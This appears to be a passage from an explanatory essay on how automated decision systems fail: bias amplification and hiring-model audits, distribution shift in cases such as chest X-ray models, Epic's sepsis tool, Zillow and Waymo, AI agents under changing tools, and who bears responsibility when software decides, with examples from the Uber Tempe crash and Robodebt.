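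Hiring tools can produce a similar loop. If a tool favours men, most of the successful employees in the next set of examples will be men. One experiment suggests that language models can develop a bias in this way even when the groups don't differ. The recruitment-training firm SocialTalent reports in its article *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* that models made hiring decisions about four invented ethnic groups that were equally likely to succeed. The models segregated the groups about 65% more than people had in an earlier psychology experiment. The experiment simulated only one scenario, so it can't show how often hiring software does the same.

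### People who pick up a system's bias

Glickman and Sharot used the same task with faces to test whether people learn a bias from a model. First, 50 people looked at sets of faces for half a second each and called 53% of the sets sad, though exactly half were. A model trained on their answers called 65% of them sad.

Another 50 people then judged new sets and saw the model's answer after giving their own. Before they had seen any of the model's answers, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last of six rounds, they called 61% sad. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for each set, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it.

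People who saw other people's answers showed no such change. People changed their minds in 11% of disagreements with another person and 33% of disagreements with the model. The model's reputation was part of the reason, because people who thought its answers came from a human reached only 55%.

The same thing happened with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. After looking at these pictures, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before.

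People can also learn good judgement from software. In another experiment, participants estimated what share of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced them as strongly as the accurate one, but they believed it had influenced them less. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these effects last or retrain the model on the second group's answers. They therefore showed bias passing from people to a model and back to people, but not whether it would keep growing.

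In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in hiring. In their experiment, 528 people read CVs for various jobs and chose three of five candidates to interview. The researchers had checked that the White and non-White candidates were about equally qualified. People chose the two groups at equal rates when the AI recommendations were neutral or absent. When a simulated AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job.

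Since the candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing obvious by following the AI. A recruiter would be more likely to object if the software passed over a clearly better candidate. But when candidates are hard to rank, a recruiter who approves every recommendation will pass on the software's bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, also objects to putting all the responsibility on users. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), she says the scientists who build the systems know the risks and need to reduce the bias.

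### Audits of models that screen job applicants

Employers have a practical interest in whether the hiring software they use is biased, and courts are considering the question in *Mobley v. Workday*, where applicants are suing a supplier of screening tools. Researchers usually test for bias by submitting CVs that are identical except for names suggesting different races or genders, then comparing the responses. This method was first used to test human employers.

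Studies of bias in hiring models have produced conflicting results. A 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan, which *BiasLab* (2026) summarises, found that models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never preferred Black men's names to White men's. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 paired job postings, and found that the direction of the bias had changed over time. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. An OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while the models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither.

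The audits conflict partly because they measured different things. The 85% figure is how often White names came out ahead, even by a little, while the later audit measured the size of the gap. The 2024 audit also tested models that rank CVs by how well they match a job description, whereas *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had models act as recruiters and decide whom to call back.

The wording of a job advert can also affect which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and run. Inclusive language in adverts led some of them to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while coded language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the design of an audit can affect the result about as much as the applicant's group does.

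An employer can't rely on someone else's audit of a model, because the bias may be different with the employer's own job adverts or in the supplier's next version. Asking the model whether to use AI in hiring won't help either, because the models in *BiasLab* all favoured it.

### Why overall accuracy hides the bias

Suppose a screening tool misjudges 4% of 900 applicants from one group and 30% of 100 applicants from another. It makes 36 mistakes in the first group and 30 in the second, so it is 93.4% accurate overall, and a manager who sees only that figure may be satisfied.

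Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal this gap, but it would not have revealed the problem with the health-care software, whose cost forecasts were about as good for Black patients as for White ones. Obermeyer and colleagues found that bias only because they could compare the scores with the patients' actual health, using diagnoses and laboratory results from medical records.

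Test data can contain the same bias as the training data. If the shop checks its software against the old clerks' decisions, the software will score well for refusing the customers they wrongly refused. Amplifying the bias can even raise the score, because always answering "woman" was the most accurate strategy when the cook's back was turned.

When a firm retrains its software, fairness may also change even if accuracy stays about the same. Training usually starts from random numbers, and Wang and Russakovsky note that different starting points barely affect a model's accuracy but seem to affect its fairness more. They advise developers to train several times and report the range of results.

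### The reply that people are biased too

Defenders of automation reply that people also discriminate, and that human discrimination is harder to prove. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who rejects an applicant can nearly always give an acceptable reason, and may sincerely believe it. With software, an investigator can rerun old decisions, as with the refunds, and inspect the label and the training data.

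The health-care study, which Mullainathan co-wrote, supports this view. Once the researchers identified the faulty label, replacing it removed most of the measured bias in a test on millions of patients. Changing how thousands of doctors and administrators make decisions would have taken far longer. The hiring audits also give some support, since GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants much as human employers have in field experiments, but OpenAI's 2026 model did not. A firm that went back to human recruiters to avoid bias might therefore increase it.

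Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors say that these benefits don't come automatically. Someone has to keep the training data and the definition of the label. Auditors need to know which group each person belongs to, even if the software never uses that information. They also need a measure of the real outcome that is independent of the label. Obermeyer and colleagues had all of this, but they describe such access as rare, because most widely used algorithms are proprietary.

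Small gaps in callback rates between groups take many cases to detect. If an employer calls back about a quarter of its applicants, it would need roughly 6,500 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.12 percentage points in its own records. It can find the gap more easily by running pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent group through the software, if it uses its own job adverts and repeats the test whenever the model changes.

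Someone also has to check the model for bias. The Dutch tax authority's risk model in the childcare benefits scandal used nationality as an input, which anyone who read the list of inputs could have seen.

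## Failure under conditions unlike the training data

Refund software can make many mistakes on this year's requests even if it has every relevant fact and treated all groups of customers fairly on last year's. Training fits a system to past cases, which may differ from the cases it handles in use. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* again stand for the facts the software has and *y* for the right answer. How often each combination of the two occurs can be written in two ways:

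P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), while the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a shop that has only sold kettles starts selling sofas. Its refund policy stays the same, but its software was not trained on messages about torn fabric.

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(*y*), while the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose 60% of customers with a faulty kettle write that it won't switch on, and so do 20% of customers whose kettle is fine. If 5% of the kettles in refund claims are faulty, a customer who writes this has a 14% chance of having a faulty one. If the supplier then ships a bad batch and the share of faulty kettles rises to 30%, that chance rises to 56%. Refusing these customers a refund, which was usually right before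 the bad batch, is then wrong more often than not.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between an input *x* and its correct output *y*, written P(*y* | *x*). If the shop extends its deadline for claims from 30 days to 60, it should pay a claim made after 45 days, even though it was right to refuse an identical claim before the change.

Real events often combine all three. A recession changes who applies for loans, how many borrowers default and which kinds of borrower default.

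### How errors rise when the software stays the same

Suppose the software gets 2% of familiar cases wrong and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If *u* is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, then:

total error rate = (1 − *u*) × 2% + *u* × 30%

The total error rate is 2.3% when 1% of cases are unfamiliar and 7.6% when 20% are. A shop with 100,000 requests a year would go from about 2,300 wrong decisions to 7,600 without any change to the software.

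A test before launch gives little warning of this. A random sample of 1,000 past requests would contain about ten unfamiliar ones, which is too few to tell a 30% error rate from a 10% one. The test can even favour the product that will do worse after the shift. A rival that gets 3% of familiar cases and 10% of unfamiliar ones wrong would have an error rate of 3.1% in the test and look worse. After the shift, its error rate would be 4.4%, compared with 7.6% for the first product.

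### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Some systems do badly on new cases because they rely on a clue that happened to work in the training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

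When tested on new images from Mount Sinai and NIH, a model trained on images from both had a 0.931 probability of ranking an image with pneumonia above one without. On images from Indiana, the probability was 0.815. It was also much lower within each of the original hospitals, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined test was easier because many of its comparisons paired a Mount Sinai image with an NIH one, and a model can get most of those right by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave a probability of 0.861.

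A separate model correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated which hospital it came from.

Zech and colleagues then varied how useful the shortcut was. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 in the ordinary test, on new patients from those hospitals, and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the shortcut raised the ordinary test score to 0.899 and lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

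The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. In two of the study's five comparisons, models did about as well at a new hospital as at their own. But performance can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for spotting COVID-19 on two sets of X-rays from one institution. It scored 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which included patients from almost a year later.

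### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the sepsis stay higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

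The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors still made the treatment decisions. If software had ordered antibiotics for everyone it flagged, it would have treated about 6,100 patients who did not have sepsis.

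Distribution shift explains only part of this poor result. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Billing codes are a proxy label, like the cost of care in the previous section. Differences between hospitals are better evidence of shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the model.

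In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits.

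The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. Even with locally set thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

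### Zillow's house purchases

The property website Zillow lost money when the market changed. Its Zillow Offers business, which began in 2018, used software to forecast house prices, bought homes, renovated them and resold them. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It lost about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow closed the business that November, and GeekWire puts its loss for the whole year at $881 million.

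Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company expected. According to Bank of America figures cited in Fortune (2021), sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48% higher in May than a year earlier, but the growth later slowed to about 3%. This change in the market looks like concept shift, in which the same house no longer sells for what it would have a few months before. The resulting forecast errors don't cancel out across thousands of purchases, because a change in the whole market makes most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

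Other explanations also fit. Two weeks before it closed the business, Zillow paused its buying and blamed a shortage of workers for renovations. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company also said the business would need too much capital. Bisnow notes that Zillow's competitors Opendoor and Offerpad began to cut their purchases in the summer because they worried about predicting the market. Zillow's managers could have done the same, so their decision to keep buying may have mattered as much as the forecasts. The company's later estimates erred in the other direction. Homes resold for more than it expected, and its write-downs were $160 million below the midpoint of its forecast range.

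### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which claims a good overall safety record, runs driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

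In a filing to California's regulators, Waymo (2026) says the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The company suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though this total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams.

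Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) quotes a text message from the mayor saying that one Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo said at a city hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars.

Waymo's robotaxis could handle a dark traffic light. The unfamiliar condition during the San Francisco power outage was that hundreds of them met dark lights on the same evening and depended on the same 70 people. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, called this an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

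Experts disagree about the remedy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without any connection, and that less human involvement would make them safer.

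Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Neither would help much with other kinds of disruption. In July 2026, the mayor asked for state rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on Independence Day (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused the service again when cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

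### Why the system gives no warning

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in about 95% of the cases where its confidence is 95%. A system that is well calibrated on familiar cases may not be on others, so its confidence may not fall when conditions change.

After the shop extends its deadline to 60 days, the old software will refuse a claim made after 45 days with the same high confidence as before, because it calculates confidence from the claim, which has not changed. Confidence can even rise with new kinds of input. Suppose the shop fitted a formula to claims for kettles costing £20 to £60, and the formula adds points towards refusal for every pound claimed. A claim for a £900 sofa will get so many points that the formula's confidence in refusal will be almost 100%, although the data included no sofas.

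In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating confidence while they made the test data less and less like the training data, for example by blurring photographs. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. Combining several separately trained models worked best.

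The X-ray models had the same problem. On a graph of actual against predicted risk, a well-calibrated model follows a line with a slope of 1. Zech and colleagues found a slope of 0.047 for the model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for the reverse. The Mount Sinai model's ranking of patients worsened much less at NIH, with its AUC falling from 0.802 to 0.717. A hospital could therefore still use the model's ranking to decide which images a radiologist should read first, but the model's risk percentages would be badly misleading.

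### Defences and their limits

Firms can detect some changes without statistics. The shop, for example, knows when it extends its deadline and can change the rule the same day. For changes that nobody announces, firms can monitor for drift by comparing recent inputs, decisions and errors with earlier ones.

Comparing inputs is quick and would reveal the arrival of sofas within days. It would also raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as the Christmas rush, and it can miss concept shift completely. To detect concept shift, someone has to check decisions against the right answers. If staff check 300 decisions a month and spot every error, they would find about 7 errors at an error rate of 2.3%. If the rate rose to 7.6%, they would find about 23, an increase that is hard to miss. If it rose only to 3.5%, they would find 10 or 11, which could easily be chance.

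A system can also change the data used to check its accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered laboratory cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The model would then seem more accurate because people acted on its alerts. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after launch, which makes a large effect less likely. But Wong and colleagues say the problem has no standard solution.

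Another defence is to screen each request and send unfamiliar ones to a person. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar requests and, by mistake, 5% of familiar ones. In a normal year, with 1% of 100,000 requests unfamiliar, staff would read 5,850 flagged requests containing about 370 of the software's errors, nearly three times as many as in a random sample of the same size. If the unfamiliar share rose to 20%, the flagged requests would contain about 5,500 of the software's 7,600 errors, but staff would have to read 22,000 requests.

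Detectors also measure how different a case looks, and that difference may not matter to the decision. A claim for a red kettle may look new when the shop has only sold white ones, while a claim made after 45 days looks normal.

Software abstains when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. This works well when difficult cases come one at a time. But a shift in conditions makes many cases difficult at once, and staff hired for 5,850 cases can't handle 22,000. Waymo's cars abstained that evening, and the wait for answers helped to block the streets. Delays do less harm in work such as refunds, which can wait until the next morning.

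Retraining adapts the software to the new conditions, but only once there are enough new cases with known correct answers. That may take the shop a few weeks and a bank several years, and the old software keeps making decisions in the meantime. The conditions may also change back. If the shop retrains its software while the bad batch of kettles is on sale, the new version will be too generous once the batch has sold out.

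### AI agents when tools and rules change

AI agents also face unfamiliar conditions because they depend on tools that other people keep changing. For example, a courier might rename "parcel number" as "shipment number" in its tracking system. A clerk would hardly notice, but several studies from 2026 found that such changes can cause an agent to make mistakes.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives the example of a map tool renamed from "search_map_coordinates" to "search_for_map_coordinates". A model trained to imitate worked examples tended to keep using the old name. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, sometimes switched to the new one.

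*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with renamed fields, outdated examples and irrelevant extra tools. These changes caused failures even though the tools still did the same job. Software that repaired the model's requests during use recovered from these failures without retraining. An automatic check could detect most of the failures, so a firm has a good chance of noticing them.

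*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) found that training agents on changed tools helped them handle new combinations of the changes used in training, but not new kinds of change. An agent prepared for renamed fields can therefore still fail when the courier reorganises its records in some other way.

Changes to the rules themselves are harder to spot, because a request can go through normally and still be wrong. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents had to learn how an environment worked while its rules changed without notice. Keeping the rules fixed raised scores by 6.2% on average, and by as much as 14.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It made almost no difference to GPT-6-Sol, which was already performing close to its best. The weakest models also gained less than 1%, but because they could barely learn the rules even when nothing changed. Most models improved more when given enough evidence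 about the rules than when they had to find it themselves.

Superficial changes can also slow agents down. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that new layouts or characters could make agents learn a game more slowly even though its rules were the same.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reported more reassuring results. Most models recovered reliably when a tool returned an error, took too long or sent a garbled reply, but some still had trouble when the user's instructions were reworded. The tests did not include new versions of a tool or reorganised data, the changes that caused problems in the other studies.

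### When broader training helps

The total error rate depends heavily on the share of cases that are unfamiliar, and broader training can reduce that share. Software trained only on kettle claims has no training data about sofas, but a large language model's training text includes plenty about furniture, power cuts and floods. If broader training cut the unfamiliar share from 20% to 5%, the shop's total error rate would fall from 7.6% to 3.4%, even if the software got no better at the remaining unfamiliar cases.

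The X-ray study gives some support for this. The model trained on data from two hospitals did worse in Indiana than at those hospitals, but its score of 0.815 there was higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the models trained on data from one hospital each. Indiana had so few cases of pneumonia that these differences could be due to chance.

Newer models are also better at learning during a task. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI systems can learn unfamiliar games, rose steeply during 2026. But a game gives the player feedback after each move, while refund software may get none after it wrongly refuses a customer. Broad training also can't cover a policy the shop adopted last week.

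People struggle with unfamiliar conditions too. During San Francisco's power cut, police had to direct traffic at junctions, and most of the drivers caught in traffic jams were human. Waymo's filing reports how many long stops its own cars made but has no matching figure for human drivers, so it can't show which handled the power cut better.

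## Who is responsible when no person decided

A welfare agency uses software to decide each month whose benefits continue, and the software adjusts itself as cases close. It stops one man's payments because he has been receiving irregular deposits, which it has learned to link with fraud. The deposits are from his sister, to feed her son, who is staying with him. The man misses his rent, and when he asks who decided to stop his payments, the agency can't name anyone.

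Missing facts, learned bias or unfamiliar conditions could have caused this mistake. Critics of full automation also complain that nobody is held responsible for it.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that someone can be blamed for a harm only if she had control over what happened, so that she could have acted differently, and knew the relevant facts. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that learning machines can leave nobody who meets both conditions. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what it will do, so she is responsible for the results of using it as intended. If a flaw makes it do something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

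Matthias gives the example of a lift system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale. The error need not be a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

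He also considers the usual remedy, a human expert who checks each output. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He writes that if an expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machines. Similarly, a welfare agency that bought software to employ fewer caseworkers would have little reason to use it if it kept enough caseworkers to check every output.

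Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and blaming them for the choices of a truly autonomous machine would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

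He thinks requiring human approval would only postpone the problem, because the speed of combat will push armies to drop the requirement. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to tell friend from enemy. The same applies to a caseworker who approves stopping a payment because of a fraud score she can't check.

Neither argument applies easily to the benefit case. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely hard to predict, the officer who uses it can be responsible, just as an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss. Benefit software is much closer to artillery than to his imagined aircraft. Developers often stop a model's learning before they release it, and even if it keeps learning, the agency can measure how often it is wrong. If 1% of its stops are mistakes and it stops 50,000 payments a year, about 500 people will wrongly lose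 their money. The official who approved the software couldn't know this man would be one of them, but she could know there would be hundreds like him and arrange quick appeals. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that participants in the debate have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing.

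Culpability, or blame for doing wrong, is hard to assign for the stopped payment because many people contributed to it, including the developers, the bank that supplied the data, the manager who set the threshold and the caseworker on duty. If none of them could have foreseen or prevented the result, each has a fair excuse. When people can regularly excuse themselves, they have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to get compensation. Large organisations had this problem long before AI, and political theorists call it the problem of many hands.

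Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's actions to other people, even when nobody is looking for someone to blame. The caseworker can tell the man that his payments have stopped, but she doesn't know why and can't judge whether she was right to go along with the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the similar example of a doctor who can't explain to a patient how a diagnostic system reached its answer.

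Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a body, such as a parliament, that can question them and impose consequences. When caseworkers made the decisions, a parliamentary committee could ask how they used their discretion. Software moves much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Many are employed by private contractors, which may refuse to disclose how their systems work. A committee that asks how many people lost benefits because of deposits from relatives may get no answer.

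Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. People can fail to meet it because they don't see it as their job, or because they lack the training, power or motivation to do it. The contractor's product manager might believe her only task is to catch more fraud. A caseworker might suspect the software is wrong but have neither the time to investigate nor the courage to miss her targets.

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Under a scheme that requires no proof of fault, the man could receive compensation without learning what happened. Reasons attached to a model's outputs would help the caseworker explain the decision, but they might come too late for anyone to prevent it.

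### Do the gaps exist, and do they matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. For example, people might come to expect whoever signs the contract for benefit software to answer for its mistakes. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp also deny the gap, arguing that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either nobody's fault or indirectly the fault of its designers, makers or regulators. They see the real problem as building machines whose risks are morally acceptable.

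If Tigard is right that our practices of blame can adapt, the culpability gap closes. His reply also helps with moral accountability, because the official who signed the contract would owe the man an explanation. But the official can't give reasons that nobody can get out of the model. This duty to explain also doesn't give parliament access to the contractor's records or give a caseworker time to look into her suspicions, so the gaps in public accountability and active responsibility stay open until someone changes how the agency works. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's reply deals with culpability too. Their demand for acceptable risk is a demand for active responsibility, but making that demand doesn't ensure that anyone meets it.

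Peter Königs (2022) grants that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks we need not worry much about them. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes Königs's main reason, that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led a system to do harm is still to blame. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had earlier compared such cases to a bridge that collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that standards of care are settled for bridges but still disputed for AI. If engineers set the AI standard themselves, they may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault.

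Champagne thinks Königs contradicts himself by describing a responsibility gap that is not a problem, which he compares to a calamity that bothers nobody. He adds that engineers aren't being careless when they have no way to foresee a machine's behaviour. But he means machines with something like free will, which he says we have not yet built. Benefit software has a measurable error rate and an owner who can switch it off, so Königs's reply works better for it than for Champagne's robots.

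Königs's argument still covers only part of the problem. He narrows the culpability gap and asks us to tolerate the rest, which is reasonable if the rest consists of real accidents. But even if everyone took proper care, the man would not know why his money stopped, and parliament would not know how many others had lost theirs. Königs wants engineers to do more to foresee and limit harm, as active responsibility requires, but he does not explain how they would get the means and motivation to do so.

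*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that gaps in responsibility are sometimes an advantage of autonomous machines, because people often face choices in which every option sacrifices something morally important. A hospital deciding which of two patients gets the last bed may face such a choice, but a welfare agency that wrongly stops a man's payments does not, because it could have kept paying him.

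Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement so that at least one person understands what the system can and can't do, knows that she may have to answer for it, and is able to carry out that role. In the benefit case, this could be a named official who can restart payments the same day. Naming an official without giving her that ability would create a different injustice, because she would take the blame for decisions she could not control.

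### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the information they had in the control room was misleading.

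A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an operator is being blamed fairly or is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her phone was streaming a television show, and investigators found that she had been looking down for about a third of the trip.

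The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path each time. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for a second, a precaution Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

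The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the cabin recordings that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

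Vasquez had working brakes and a clear duty to watch the road, so she does not fully fit Elish's idea. But people who watch a machine work well for hours often stop paying attention, and Uber did little to prevent that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is too simple to hold only the driver responsible. Uber chose to test unsafe features on public roads, and Arizona allowed it to attract technology companies. They think Uber and Arizona share some of the blame and owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

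### Robodebt

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme involved much simpler technology. The government wanted to find people who had not declared all their earnings while on benefits. The welfare agency, Centrelink, assessed income every fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. When declared income didn't match the tax records, staff used to ask employers for details or the person for payslips. Robodebt's software sent the person a notice instead. If she didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips, it spread her annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

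Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and spent the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She earned nothing while she was on it, so she received the right amount. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut each payment by A$450. The software would therefore bill her for A$5,850 she didn't owe.

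A Royal Commission, an independent inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on the scheme's history in 2023. In late 2014, a government lawyer advised that the law did not allow officials to calculate debts this way. In early 2015, a briefing for the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, said the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that reached cabinet said it would not. Trials began in 2015, and the online system followed in 2016. By the end of that year, it was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year.

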